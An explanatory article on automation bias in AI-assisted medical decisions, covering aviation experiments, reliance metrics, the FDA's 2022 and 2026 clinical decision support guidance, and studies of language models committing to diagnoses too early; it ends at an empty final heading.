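# Automation bias in AI-assisted medical decisions and the FDA's concern about it

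## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. For example, an electrocardiograph, the machine that records the heart's electrical activity, prints a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation above the tracing. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, so the doctor prescribes a blood thinner without studying the tracing, which would have shown the error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of such false readings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received needless rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

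Automation bias lies in how a doctor responds to the software's output, and is separate from software errors such as a false reading. A doctor can therefore have the bias while using software that is nearly always right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as a bias that emerges when a person and a system work together, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the user discounts information that contradicts the system. The bias matters in medicine because clinicians increasingly use clinical decision support software, which gives them information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when deciding which of these products to regulate.

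Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the doctor with the electrocardiogram did. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor might sign a prescription for a dangerous drug combination because the program that normally flags such combinations showed no alert. Omission errors are harder to notice on a ward because there is no bad advice on record.

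### Complacency, anchoring and justified trust

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be running well. A nurse who stops checking an infusion pump because it has worked all week is complacent, even if the pump has offered no advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias occurs when a clinician making a decision accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence to confirm it.

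Anchoring is the pull of the first information a person receives on their later judgement, whether or not that information is relevant or comes from a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studies anchoring and automation bias in pathologists who estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Suppose a pathologist would have said 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The AI estimate has moved her answer halfway towards its own. The paper treats anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias but measures it separately, because such a shift does not necessarily turn a right answer into a wrong one.

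Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a doctor may distrust a program but still follow its advice because the clinic is full. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and defines appropriate reliance strictly, as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice. Under-reliance means giving correct advice too little weight, which also harms patients. A doctor who looks at the tracing and then accepts a correct reading is doing neither.

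### The cockpit experiments

The idea comes from aviation. Airlines and safety agencies had spent years automating the cockpit to reduce human error, and in the mid-1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to ask what new errors the automation might cause. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots from "glass cockpits" (cockpits with computer displays) through simulated flights that gave them chances to make both types of error. They defined the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and attributed both types of error to this heuristic, or mental shortcut.

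People may miss things in cockpits with or without computers, so the researchers needed a group that faced the same events unaided. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, while the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction on six more.

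Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although the correct information was on their screens. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall in Skitka's study, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85. Subtracting these scores from the totals shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided students got 5.64 right and the unaided students 11.83. The aided students did better overall because they gained more on the 88 events than they lost on the 12.

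The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both types. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that errors did not fall when students worked in pairs, were told they must verify the aid's directions, or saw the word "Verify" added to each direction on the screen. Explaining the two error types beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

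These participants were students with ten minutes' practice, and noticing a gauge in the red is much simpler than assessing a sick patient. But the pattern also appeared in pilots, who had more at stake in getting the task right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots decision aids for in-flight icing. Correct advice considerably increased the number of correct responses. When the advice was inaccurate, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even when it conflicted with what they could feel in the aircraft's movement.

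### Attention as the mechanism

People may follow a machine against evidence in plain view because they weigh both and give the machine too much credit. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and proposed that attention explains much of both.

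In this account, a person has several tasks and cannot attend fully to all of them. One task has an automated aid that is usually right, so checking the aid is the easiest thing to give up, and the person shifts attention to the tasks that have no aid. Usually nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit. When the aid fails, the contrary evidence is available, but the person is no longer looking at it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the account, since practice with a reliable system mostly teaches people that checking is unnecessary.

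Manzey and colleagues describe experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants had to click on particular readings to check a diagnosis, so the experimenters could see who had checked. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the experiment. Most of these errors came from people who had not opened all the readings needed to check the diagnosis, though a minority came from people who had.

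Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to a commission error. A person may check too little or not at all, may see the contradiction but discount it, or may open the right reading without taking it in, which they compare to looking without seeing. In radiology, a radiologist could skip a region the software did not mark, see a shadow there but trust the software instead, or look at the shadow without registering it. The final report would be the same in each case, so researchers who record only the diagnosis cannot tell which route led to the error.

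### Measuring reliance

How often the doctor's answer matches the system's is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of automation bias because a doctor who agrees with a correct system may be relying on it or may already know the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the two agreed to begin with.

Researchers therefore need to know what the doctor would have said without the advice. They can compare doctors who get the advice with doctors who don't, as Skitka did with her students, or they can ask each doctor for an answer, show the advice and ask again. The second design lets researchers see each change of mind, but it also makes every doctor commit to an opinion first. Clinicians who see the software's output along with the scan don't have to do that.

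Where the first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. If the advice is wrong, the doctor can keep the right answer or abandon it. If the advice is right, the doctor can take it or hold on to the wrong answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that turn these counts into rates, and from them come the two figures that matter most here:

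- Rate of switching from right to wrong = right answers abandoned after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.
- Rate of rejecting right advice = wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.

In medical experiments, the usual sign of automation bias is a switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, sometimes called a "negative consultation". Rosbach and colleagues counted these switches and reported a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts. Rates from different studies may not be comparable, because a study may divide the count by all decisions or only by those in which the advice was wrong, which is usually a far smaller number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction" among the common measures. This is how often people change their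 first answer to match the advice, and on its own it doesn't separate switches that correct an error from those that introduce one.

For answers on a scale, such as the pathologist's percentage, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The pathologist who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing advice of 60% has a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. It also doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so a weight of 0.5 can be sensible when the advice is good but harmful when it is bad.

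### An average that hides the bias

An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. A doctor working alone makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients, and an AI is right for 900. With the AI's advice, the doctor is right in 855 of the 900 cases where the AI is right. In the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, the doctor is right in 40 with its advice, but would have been right in 80 alone.

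| | Cases | Doctor alone is right | Doctor with AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 895 (89.5%) |

The bottom row shows that overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, a real gain. But when the AI is wrong, the doctor's accuracy halves. As a result, 40 patients whom the doctor alone would have judged correctly now get the wrong diagnosis, and they are different people from the 135 who benefit.

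If advice only ever moves the doctor towards the AI's answer, the doctor abandons 40 of 80 right answers after wrong advice, a right-to-wrong rate of 50%. In the 180 cases where the doctor would have been wrong and the AI is right, the doctor accepts the advice in 135 and rejects it in 45, or 25%. The doctor therefore over-relies and under-relies on the AI, but the switch fraction (175 changes in 260 disagreements, or 67%) doesn't show either problem.

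The doctor's results could reflect bias or sensible deference to a better diagnostician. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would be right in 900 cases, five more than this doctor, so blanket deference is not obviously foolish. But it cannot catch the AI's errors, and catching them is the reason for having a doctor there. A doctor who took all the good advice and refused all the bad would be right in 980 cases, though nobody achieves this in practice. Still, the 80 correct unaided answers show that those cases held enough information for this doctor to get them right, and the doctor got only half of them right after seeing the AI's wrong advice.

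The average also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the software moves to a hospital where it is right in only 700 cases of 1,000, and the doctor is still correct 95% of the time after right advice and 40% after wrong advice. The doctor now gets 785 cases right, fewer than the 800 achieved alone. Below an AI accuracy of about 73%, the doctor does better without it. A real doctor might notice the decline and grow more careful, but nobody could predict it from the first hospital's average alone. Reporting the results separately for right and wrong advice makes the risk visible. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%.

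## What does the FDA say about automation bias?

The FDA uses the term automation bias in the sense given above in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Congress exempted software from the definition of a device if it meets certain criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The criteria do not mention automation bias, but the FDA introduces the idea when interpreting them.

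### The four criteria

Software falls outside the device definition only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records the body's signals.
2. The software displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
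3. The software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The software enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that reports atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing, as in the false reading described earlier, is analysing a pattern, so it fails Criterion 1 and is a device, however doctors respond to it. Once a clinician has confirmed the diagnosis and entered it in the patient's record, a second program can use it to offer a prioritised list of treatments. That program can meet Criterion 3, and if it also meets the other three criteria, it is not a device.

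Automation bias therefore matters to a product's legal status mainly when the product works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result, and advises a professional. Programs that analyse scans or pathology slides are already devices under Criterion 1. Programs that advise patients or their caregivers are also devices, because Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals.

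### What happens when software fails

Medical software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it remains a device under FDA oversight, which can include a review before sale. For example, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. The FDA cleared the product in December 2025 through the 510(k) process, in which a developer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

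The FDA can also use enforcement discretion, which means it states that it does not intend to enforce its requirements on a type of product, even though the product may legally be a device. The developer can then sell the product without FDA review, but the law has not changed, and the agency could later withdraw the policy.

The guidance is not binding. It sets out the FDA's current reading of the Act, and a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. But a developer who ignores the guidance risks a dispute with the FDA, which decides what products to take enforcement action against.

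### The 2022 wording

The FDA (2022) discussed automation bias under Criterion 3, which it interpreted as covering software that informs or influences a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. To decide whether software stayed within that limit, the agency considered how automated the software was and how urgent the decision was, and it cited automation bias as a reason for considering each.

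The FDA said that automation bias may be more likely when software provides "a single, specific, selected output or solution" than when it provides a list of options or complete information. A user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The FDA also said that the bias increases when someone must act quickly, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

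The FDA concluded that software fails Criterion 3 if it gives a specific output or supports a time-critical decision. It interpreted "specific output" broadly, to include a risk score for a particular disease or a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. A program that estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack over ten years was therefore a device, even if it recommended no treatment. Software that gave a prioritised list of treatments could pass.

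Software for urgent decisions also failed Criterion 4. The FDA reasoned that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 wording with the corrected version.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
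| Definition of automation bias | Human over-reliance on an automated suggestion | Unchanged |
| Main discussion of the bias | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
| Statement that a single output makes the bias likelier | Present | Absent |
| Statement that urgency increases the bias | Present | Present |
| Software that gives a specific output | Fails Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 3, but gets enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other criteria |
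| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Risk scores | Fail Criterion 3 as specific outputs | The general statement is absent, and a cardiovascular risk score is among the examples for enforcement discretion |

Under the 2026 text, a program that makes a single recommendation still fails Criterion 3, so it is legally a device. But the FDA now does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, this policy would not cover it.

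The FDA kept its rule against specific outputs but removed the psychological explanation for it. In 2022 the agency explained why one answer might be more dangerous than a list, but in the 2026 text it asserts only that software giving a specific output is not intended to support or provide recommendations. It did not say that its earlier claim about single outputs was wrong. It also still considers the "level of software automation", now under Criterion 4, but does not explain how a single output affects that level.

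The FDA kept the statement about urgency almost word for word and now supports it with a 2004 conference paper that it cited in 2022 for the statement about single outputs. Moving the statement to Criterion 4 makes little practical difference to software for urgent decisions, which already failed that criterion and still does. Such software also can't get the new enforcement discretion, because it must meet every other criterion to qualify. In the cardiovascular example, a program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events can qualify, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot.

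The guidance changed little between 6 and 29 January. The FDA's revision history describes a "minor correction" on pages 13 and 14 that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making, to match the 6 January update. Two corresponding passages in the 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions from Criterion 3. The 29 January version no longer does, so the correction probably removed leftovers from the old rule. On page 14, the FDA still says that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, so urgency still counts, though the revision history alone could suggest otherwise.

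### Whose bias, and whose lack of time?

The FDA defines automation bias as a "propensity of humans" and describes the user as lacking time to consider other information. A careless paraphrase can attribute both the bias and the lack of time to the software, as in this invented example: "Software for emergencies is prone to automation bias because it has too little time to consider other information."

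A doctor may have three minutes to choose a drug. A program searches ten years of the patient's records in a second and recommends one, but the doctor has no time to check the records. Someone who believed the paraphrase might buy a faster program or give it more data to search. Neither would give the doctor more time, and a faster answer might make the doctor more likely to accept it.

The 2022 phrase about a single output can be misread in the same way. It describes what appears on the screen, but automation bias is in how the user responds. A program might compare 20 diagnoses and display only the best one, or consider very few and display them all. Stopping the search for alternatives too soon is a fault in the software, and an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 treats it separately. Innolitics lists the proposed tests, with "premature closure" under how a device gathers and analyses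 information and "automation bias" under how it communicates.

### What developers should disclose

Criterion 4 requires that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
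- a plain description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- information about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own patient. The study results should show where the software may perform poorly, such as in a group it hasn't been tested on. The FDA asks for this information whether or not the software is proprietary, and says that some developers may need to test whether users can understand what they see.

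Two of the agency's examples show how much detail it expects. The first is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines. It can meet Criterion 4 because it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment, and lists any expected information missing from the record. The second ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It shows the clinician which patient information it used, and the decision is not urgent, but it fails the criterion because the clinician cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

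The 2026 text also lets developers give shorter explanations. In 2022 the FDA wanted a summary of the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation. It now asks for the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the user. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation than 20 pages of validation results, though a short explanation may leave out the detail that would expose a mistake.

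Disclosure lets clinicians check the software's recommendations but does not ensure that they do. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong directions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so software can meet it even if most clinicians never open the explanation.

### The legal objections

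The 2022 guidance was unpopular. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it "set a dismal record for pushback". Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act.

None of the four criteria concerns urgency, and Congress could have excluded emergency software from the exemption but did not. A critic can therefore argue that the FDA added a fifth condition, especially in 2022, when it used urgency to decide whether software was "providing recommendations" at all, even though advice is still a recommendation when a doctor has to act on it quickly.

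The FDA's reasoning is easier to defend under Criterion 4. The Act requires software to enable an independent review, and a clinician needs time to do one. On this view, urgency is evidence about whether the software meets a condition that Congress did write. The reasoning is weak because it assumes that urgent decisions never leave enough time. A warning that two drugs interact might rest on one sentence that a doctor can check in seconds, while the basis for a non-urgent cancer recommendation might take days to read. The FDA lets developers propose other ways of enabling a review, but it also says that it does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet Criterion 4.

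The rule on single recommendations raises a similar objection, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. The FDA answers that a specific output directs the clinician instead of supporting a decision. It uses enforcement discretion to relax the rule where it would be hardest to justify. For example, if a patient can safely take only one drug, a developer required to show a list would have to add drugs that the patient should not take.

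The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". It gives seven examples of software that qualifies for enforcement discretion and ten variations that do not. The variations fail because they analyse images or signals, use data whose relevance nobody has established, or support urgent decisions. Developers need to determine whether a second option would also be reasonable, but none of the variations fails for that reason.

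The FDA comes closest to a standard in an example where software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This helps developers somewhat with diagnosis but little with treatment, where several options may be reasonable for one patient. In the antibiotic example, the FDA does not explain how the developer would establish that only one antibiotic is appropriate, though doctors can often choose between several. Examples allow for changes in medical practice and differences between patients better than a fixed definition would, but they leave the developer to make the first judgement about its own product.

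The FDA issued the January 2026 revision without first seeking public comment, although it had published a draft of the 2022 guidance in 2019. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called this unusual because the changes to policy or legal interpretation were more than minor. The FDA classifies the revisions as "Level 2" guidance, a category for existing practices and minor changes that does not require prior comment. It accepts comments at any time, but says it may not act on them until it next revises the document.

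### Is the new text too loose?

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but lawyers disagree about how much it changed. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley describes the updates as incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the revision and the FDA's other device changes that week a significant shift, and Medmarc describes the rewrite as a significant relaxation.

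Developers of software for emergencies gained almost nothing from the revision of the 2022 text. But developers of long-term risk scores, or of programs that recommend one drug, may now avoid an FDA review that the 2022 text would have required.

The argument that the text is too loose starts from the warning the FDA removed. If seeing a single answer makes clinicians less likely to look for alternatives, enforcement discretion lets software reach them without FDA review when they are least likely to check its answer. Suppose a developer wrongly decides that only one treatment is appropriate for a group of patients. The doctor sees only that treatment, with nothing on the screen to suggest a mistake, and the FDA may not have reviewed the developer's decision before the product went on sale.

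To qualify for enforcement discretion, the software must still meet Criterion 4, so the clinician should be able to see the evidence behind the recommendation. The Cures Act also lets the government, after notice and a comment period, bring exempt software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the government would usually use that power after a problem had become visible, and omission errors in particular can go unnoticed for a long time.

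Doctors' organisations have raised a related worry about medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that these groups wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. Their argument also has some force against the January guidance, although they did not direct it at that guidance. Criterion 4 relies on the clinician to evaluate a recommendation, and a busy clinician has far less opportunity to test the software than the company that built it.

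### Over-reliance in the review of devices

The January guidance helps determine which software the FDA reviews. How the agency should examine over-reliance during a review is a separate question, and its plans for generative AI are still at an early stage. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not draft guidance and does not change policy. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

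The paper proposes the consequences of relying on a wrong output as one factor in judging the risk of a generative AI function. The other, Innolitics explains, is how independently the function acts, from providing information to treating a patient without supervision. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high, even though the software only provides information, because someone who wrongly stays home could die. The FDA would not consider such advice less directive if it added "talk to your doctor." Functions for patients may also rank higher because patients cannot check the output.

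The proposed tests cover automation bias, coercive language and whether users can understand the device, and false confidence counts as a safety failure. These tests examine device features that could encourage over-reliance, which is compatible with attributing the bias itself to the user. The FDA has also considered the problem outside hospital software. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* lists over-reliance among the risks of digital mental-health devices, with misdiagnosis as one possible result.

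Testing the device alone cannot measure how often clinicians over-rely on it. In the earlier invented example, such a test would measure the AI's accuracy but miss the 40 patients whom the doctor misdiagnosed only because of the AI's advice. "Shadow deployment", one of the clinical studies the FDA proposes, has the same limitation. The device runs on real cases, but its outputs are hidden from the people providing care, so nobody can follow bad advice. A prospective study could measure over-reliance by comparing the decisions of clinicians who use the device with those of clinicians who work without it. The FDA does not propose to require one for every device.

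The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Options for that monitoring include repeating the original tests, asking independent clinicians to review samples of real outputs and watching for changes in performance. These checks could reveal that a device has started to give worse advice, but finding out whether doctors are following that advice would also require recording their decisions.

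The FDA may issue formal rules. Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In October, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency planned to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. The FDA issued final guidance that month on apps that accompany prescription drugs, but it does not address whether an app is a device, as Pollard, Mikson and colleagues note in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2026). In November, Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still directed investors to the January guidance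 on that question.

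## Can the software itself settle on one answer too early?

Software can settle on one diagnosis before the evidence supports it. When a doctor does this, it is called premature closure. The software's error is separate from automation bias, because the output is just as wrong whether or not anyone trusts it. Sometimes a program compares several diagnoses but displays only one, or stops comparing them too soon.

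### How a classifier produces one label

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as diagnoses. Suppose one reads the record of a breathless patient and has three options: pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and heart failure. It might work in three steps:

1. It calculates a score for each diagnosis from the patient's data: 1.93 for pneumonia, 1.86 for a clot and 0 for heart failure.
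2. It converts the scores into probabilities. A common method, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here the results are 6.89, 6.42 and 1, which give 48%, 45% and 7%.
3. It picks the highest probability and displays "pneumonia".

The clot was almost as likely as pneumonia, but the program drops it at the third step. The doctor would see the same label if the probability of pneumonia were 98%. By the program's own figures, that label is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and a small change in the patient's temperature might have reversed the order of the top two diagnoses.

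This classifier already calculated probabilities for the alternatives, so more computing would not help. The developer could display all three probabilities, but they are useful only if they are accurate. About 45 of every 100 patients with a 45% estimate for a clot should turn out to have one. The third step also does not account for how dangerous each condition is. A clot in the lung can kill quickly, so a doctor might sensibly investigate it first even at 10%.

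### How a language model commits to a diagnosis

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on the text before it, including what the model has already written. If an early sentence names pneumonia, that word becomes part of the input for every later sentence. Those sentences may explain how the fever fits pneumonia and never mention the patient's swollen leg, which would point to a clot. The explanation reads as if it led to the diagnosis, although the diagnosis came first. A model can also change its answer partway through, so only testing can show how often the early answer persists.

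Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested the effect with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. In one experiment, the researchers kept the current patient data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate they gave the model. Raising that earlier estimate from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points.

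Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate can carry information about the patient's earlier condition. But the main model's own earlier estimates made its next estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Zeng and Zhang found more harm than benefit in all eight models they tested. These models were fairly small, and the main one ranked patients by risk barely better than chance even without its earlier estimate, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models.

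### Tests from 2024 and 2025

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or inflamed pouches in the bowel. Three models based on Llama 2 received the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. They were right in 46% to 55% of cases, compared with 59% to 68% when the researchers supplied all the information at the start.

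The researchers called the models "hasty" because they often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan. Missing information was not the only problem, since changing the order of the same information altered accuracy by up to 18%, and the models usually did better with one type of test result than with all of them. These figures come from models based on Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so they do not describe current software.

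A year later, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% correctly. The researchers then had the model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor kept a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another looked for evidence against the leading one. Accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the average cost of care fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

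Nori and colleagues read cases in which o3 alone and the panel using o3 disagreed, and thought that o3 alone "seemed to anchor on initial impressions". The panel was only slightly more accurate than o3 alone, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for anchoring comes mainly from their reading of those cases.

Script concordance tests examine how a person or a model revises a judgement. Each question gives a case and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new fact and asks how that fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. *ER-Reason* (2025), which builds similar questions from emergency notes, uses a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how well the answers agree with those of an expert panel.

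*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a set of 750 such questions. The best of four models, GPT-4o, scored 63.6%. Models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully qualified doctors. The published version covered ten models, and o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and changed their estimates when the new fact should have made no difference. This is almost the opposite of sticking with a first answer, so software that keeps a wrong diagnosis too long in one case may also abandon a correct one too soon in another.

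### Tests of newer models

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the timing of the answer. They divided 1,035 written cases into pieces and revealed one piece at a time to 11 models. In one version, the models saw the question at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of answers came within the first two pieces. In the other version, the models saw the question with the last piece.

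On cases from medical licensing questions, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, and its final answer, given after it had seen every piece of the case, was right 94.8% of the time. When the question came last, it was right 95.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 87.7% on its first answer to 93.2% on its final one. Laboratory results that appeared early were especially likely to trigger a premature answer.

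Fang and colleagues also found that models corrected wrong answers far more often than they abandoned right ones, by a ratio of up to 10.6 to 1. Zeng and Zhang's models recovered less well from their earlier estimates. This may be because the clues in a written exam case eventually point to one answer, while an intensive-care record may never make clear whether a patient will need a ventilator.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models. They removed the correct option from 250 licensing questions and let the models decline to answer. The models still chose one of the wrong options 55% to 81% of the time. Telling them to abstain when uncertain reduced the average from about 70% to 48%.

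An exam question with no right answer is artificial, so the researchers also tested the models on 861 health questions that were more realistic. The models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked necessary information but showed no obvious danger, and 5% to 36% of the time when the situation was urgent. Other language models graded the answers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Still, these models were less prone to premature closure when a case looked urgent, whereas the FDA warns that urgency makes clinicians more prone to automation bias.

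Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, concluded that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". They tested 21 models on 29 cases, presented in stages. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possible diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. But an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that listed five of six possibilities failed. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors for comparison. A failed list is consistent with settling on one answer too early, but a model could also fail by including one incorrect diagnosis.

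There is also evidence that models can do well early in a case. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a model with doctors on real patients in a Boston emergency room. The model gave second opinions at triage, at the first evaluation by a doctor and at admission. It matched or outperformed the doctors at each stage, with the widest gap at triage, when the least information was available. But even an early answer that is better than a doctor's is premature if the software presents it as settled when a test could overturn it.

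### Does the software run out of time?

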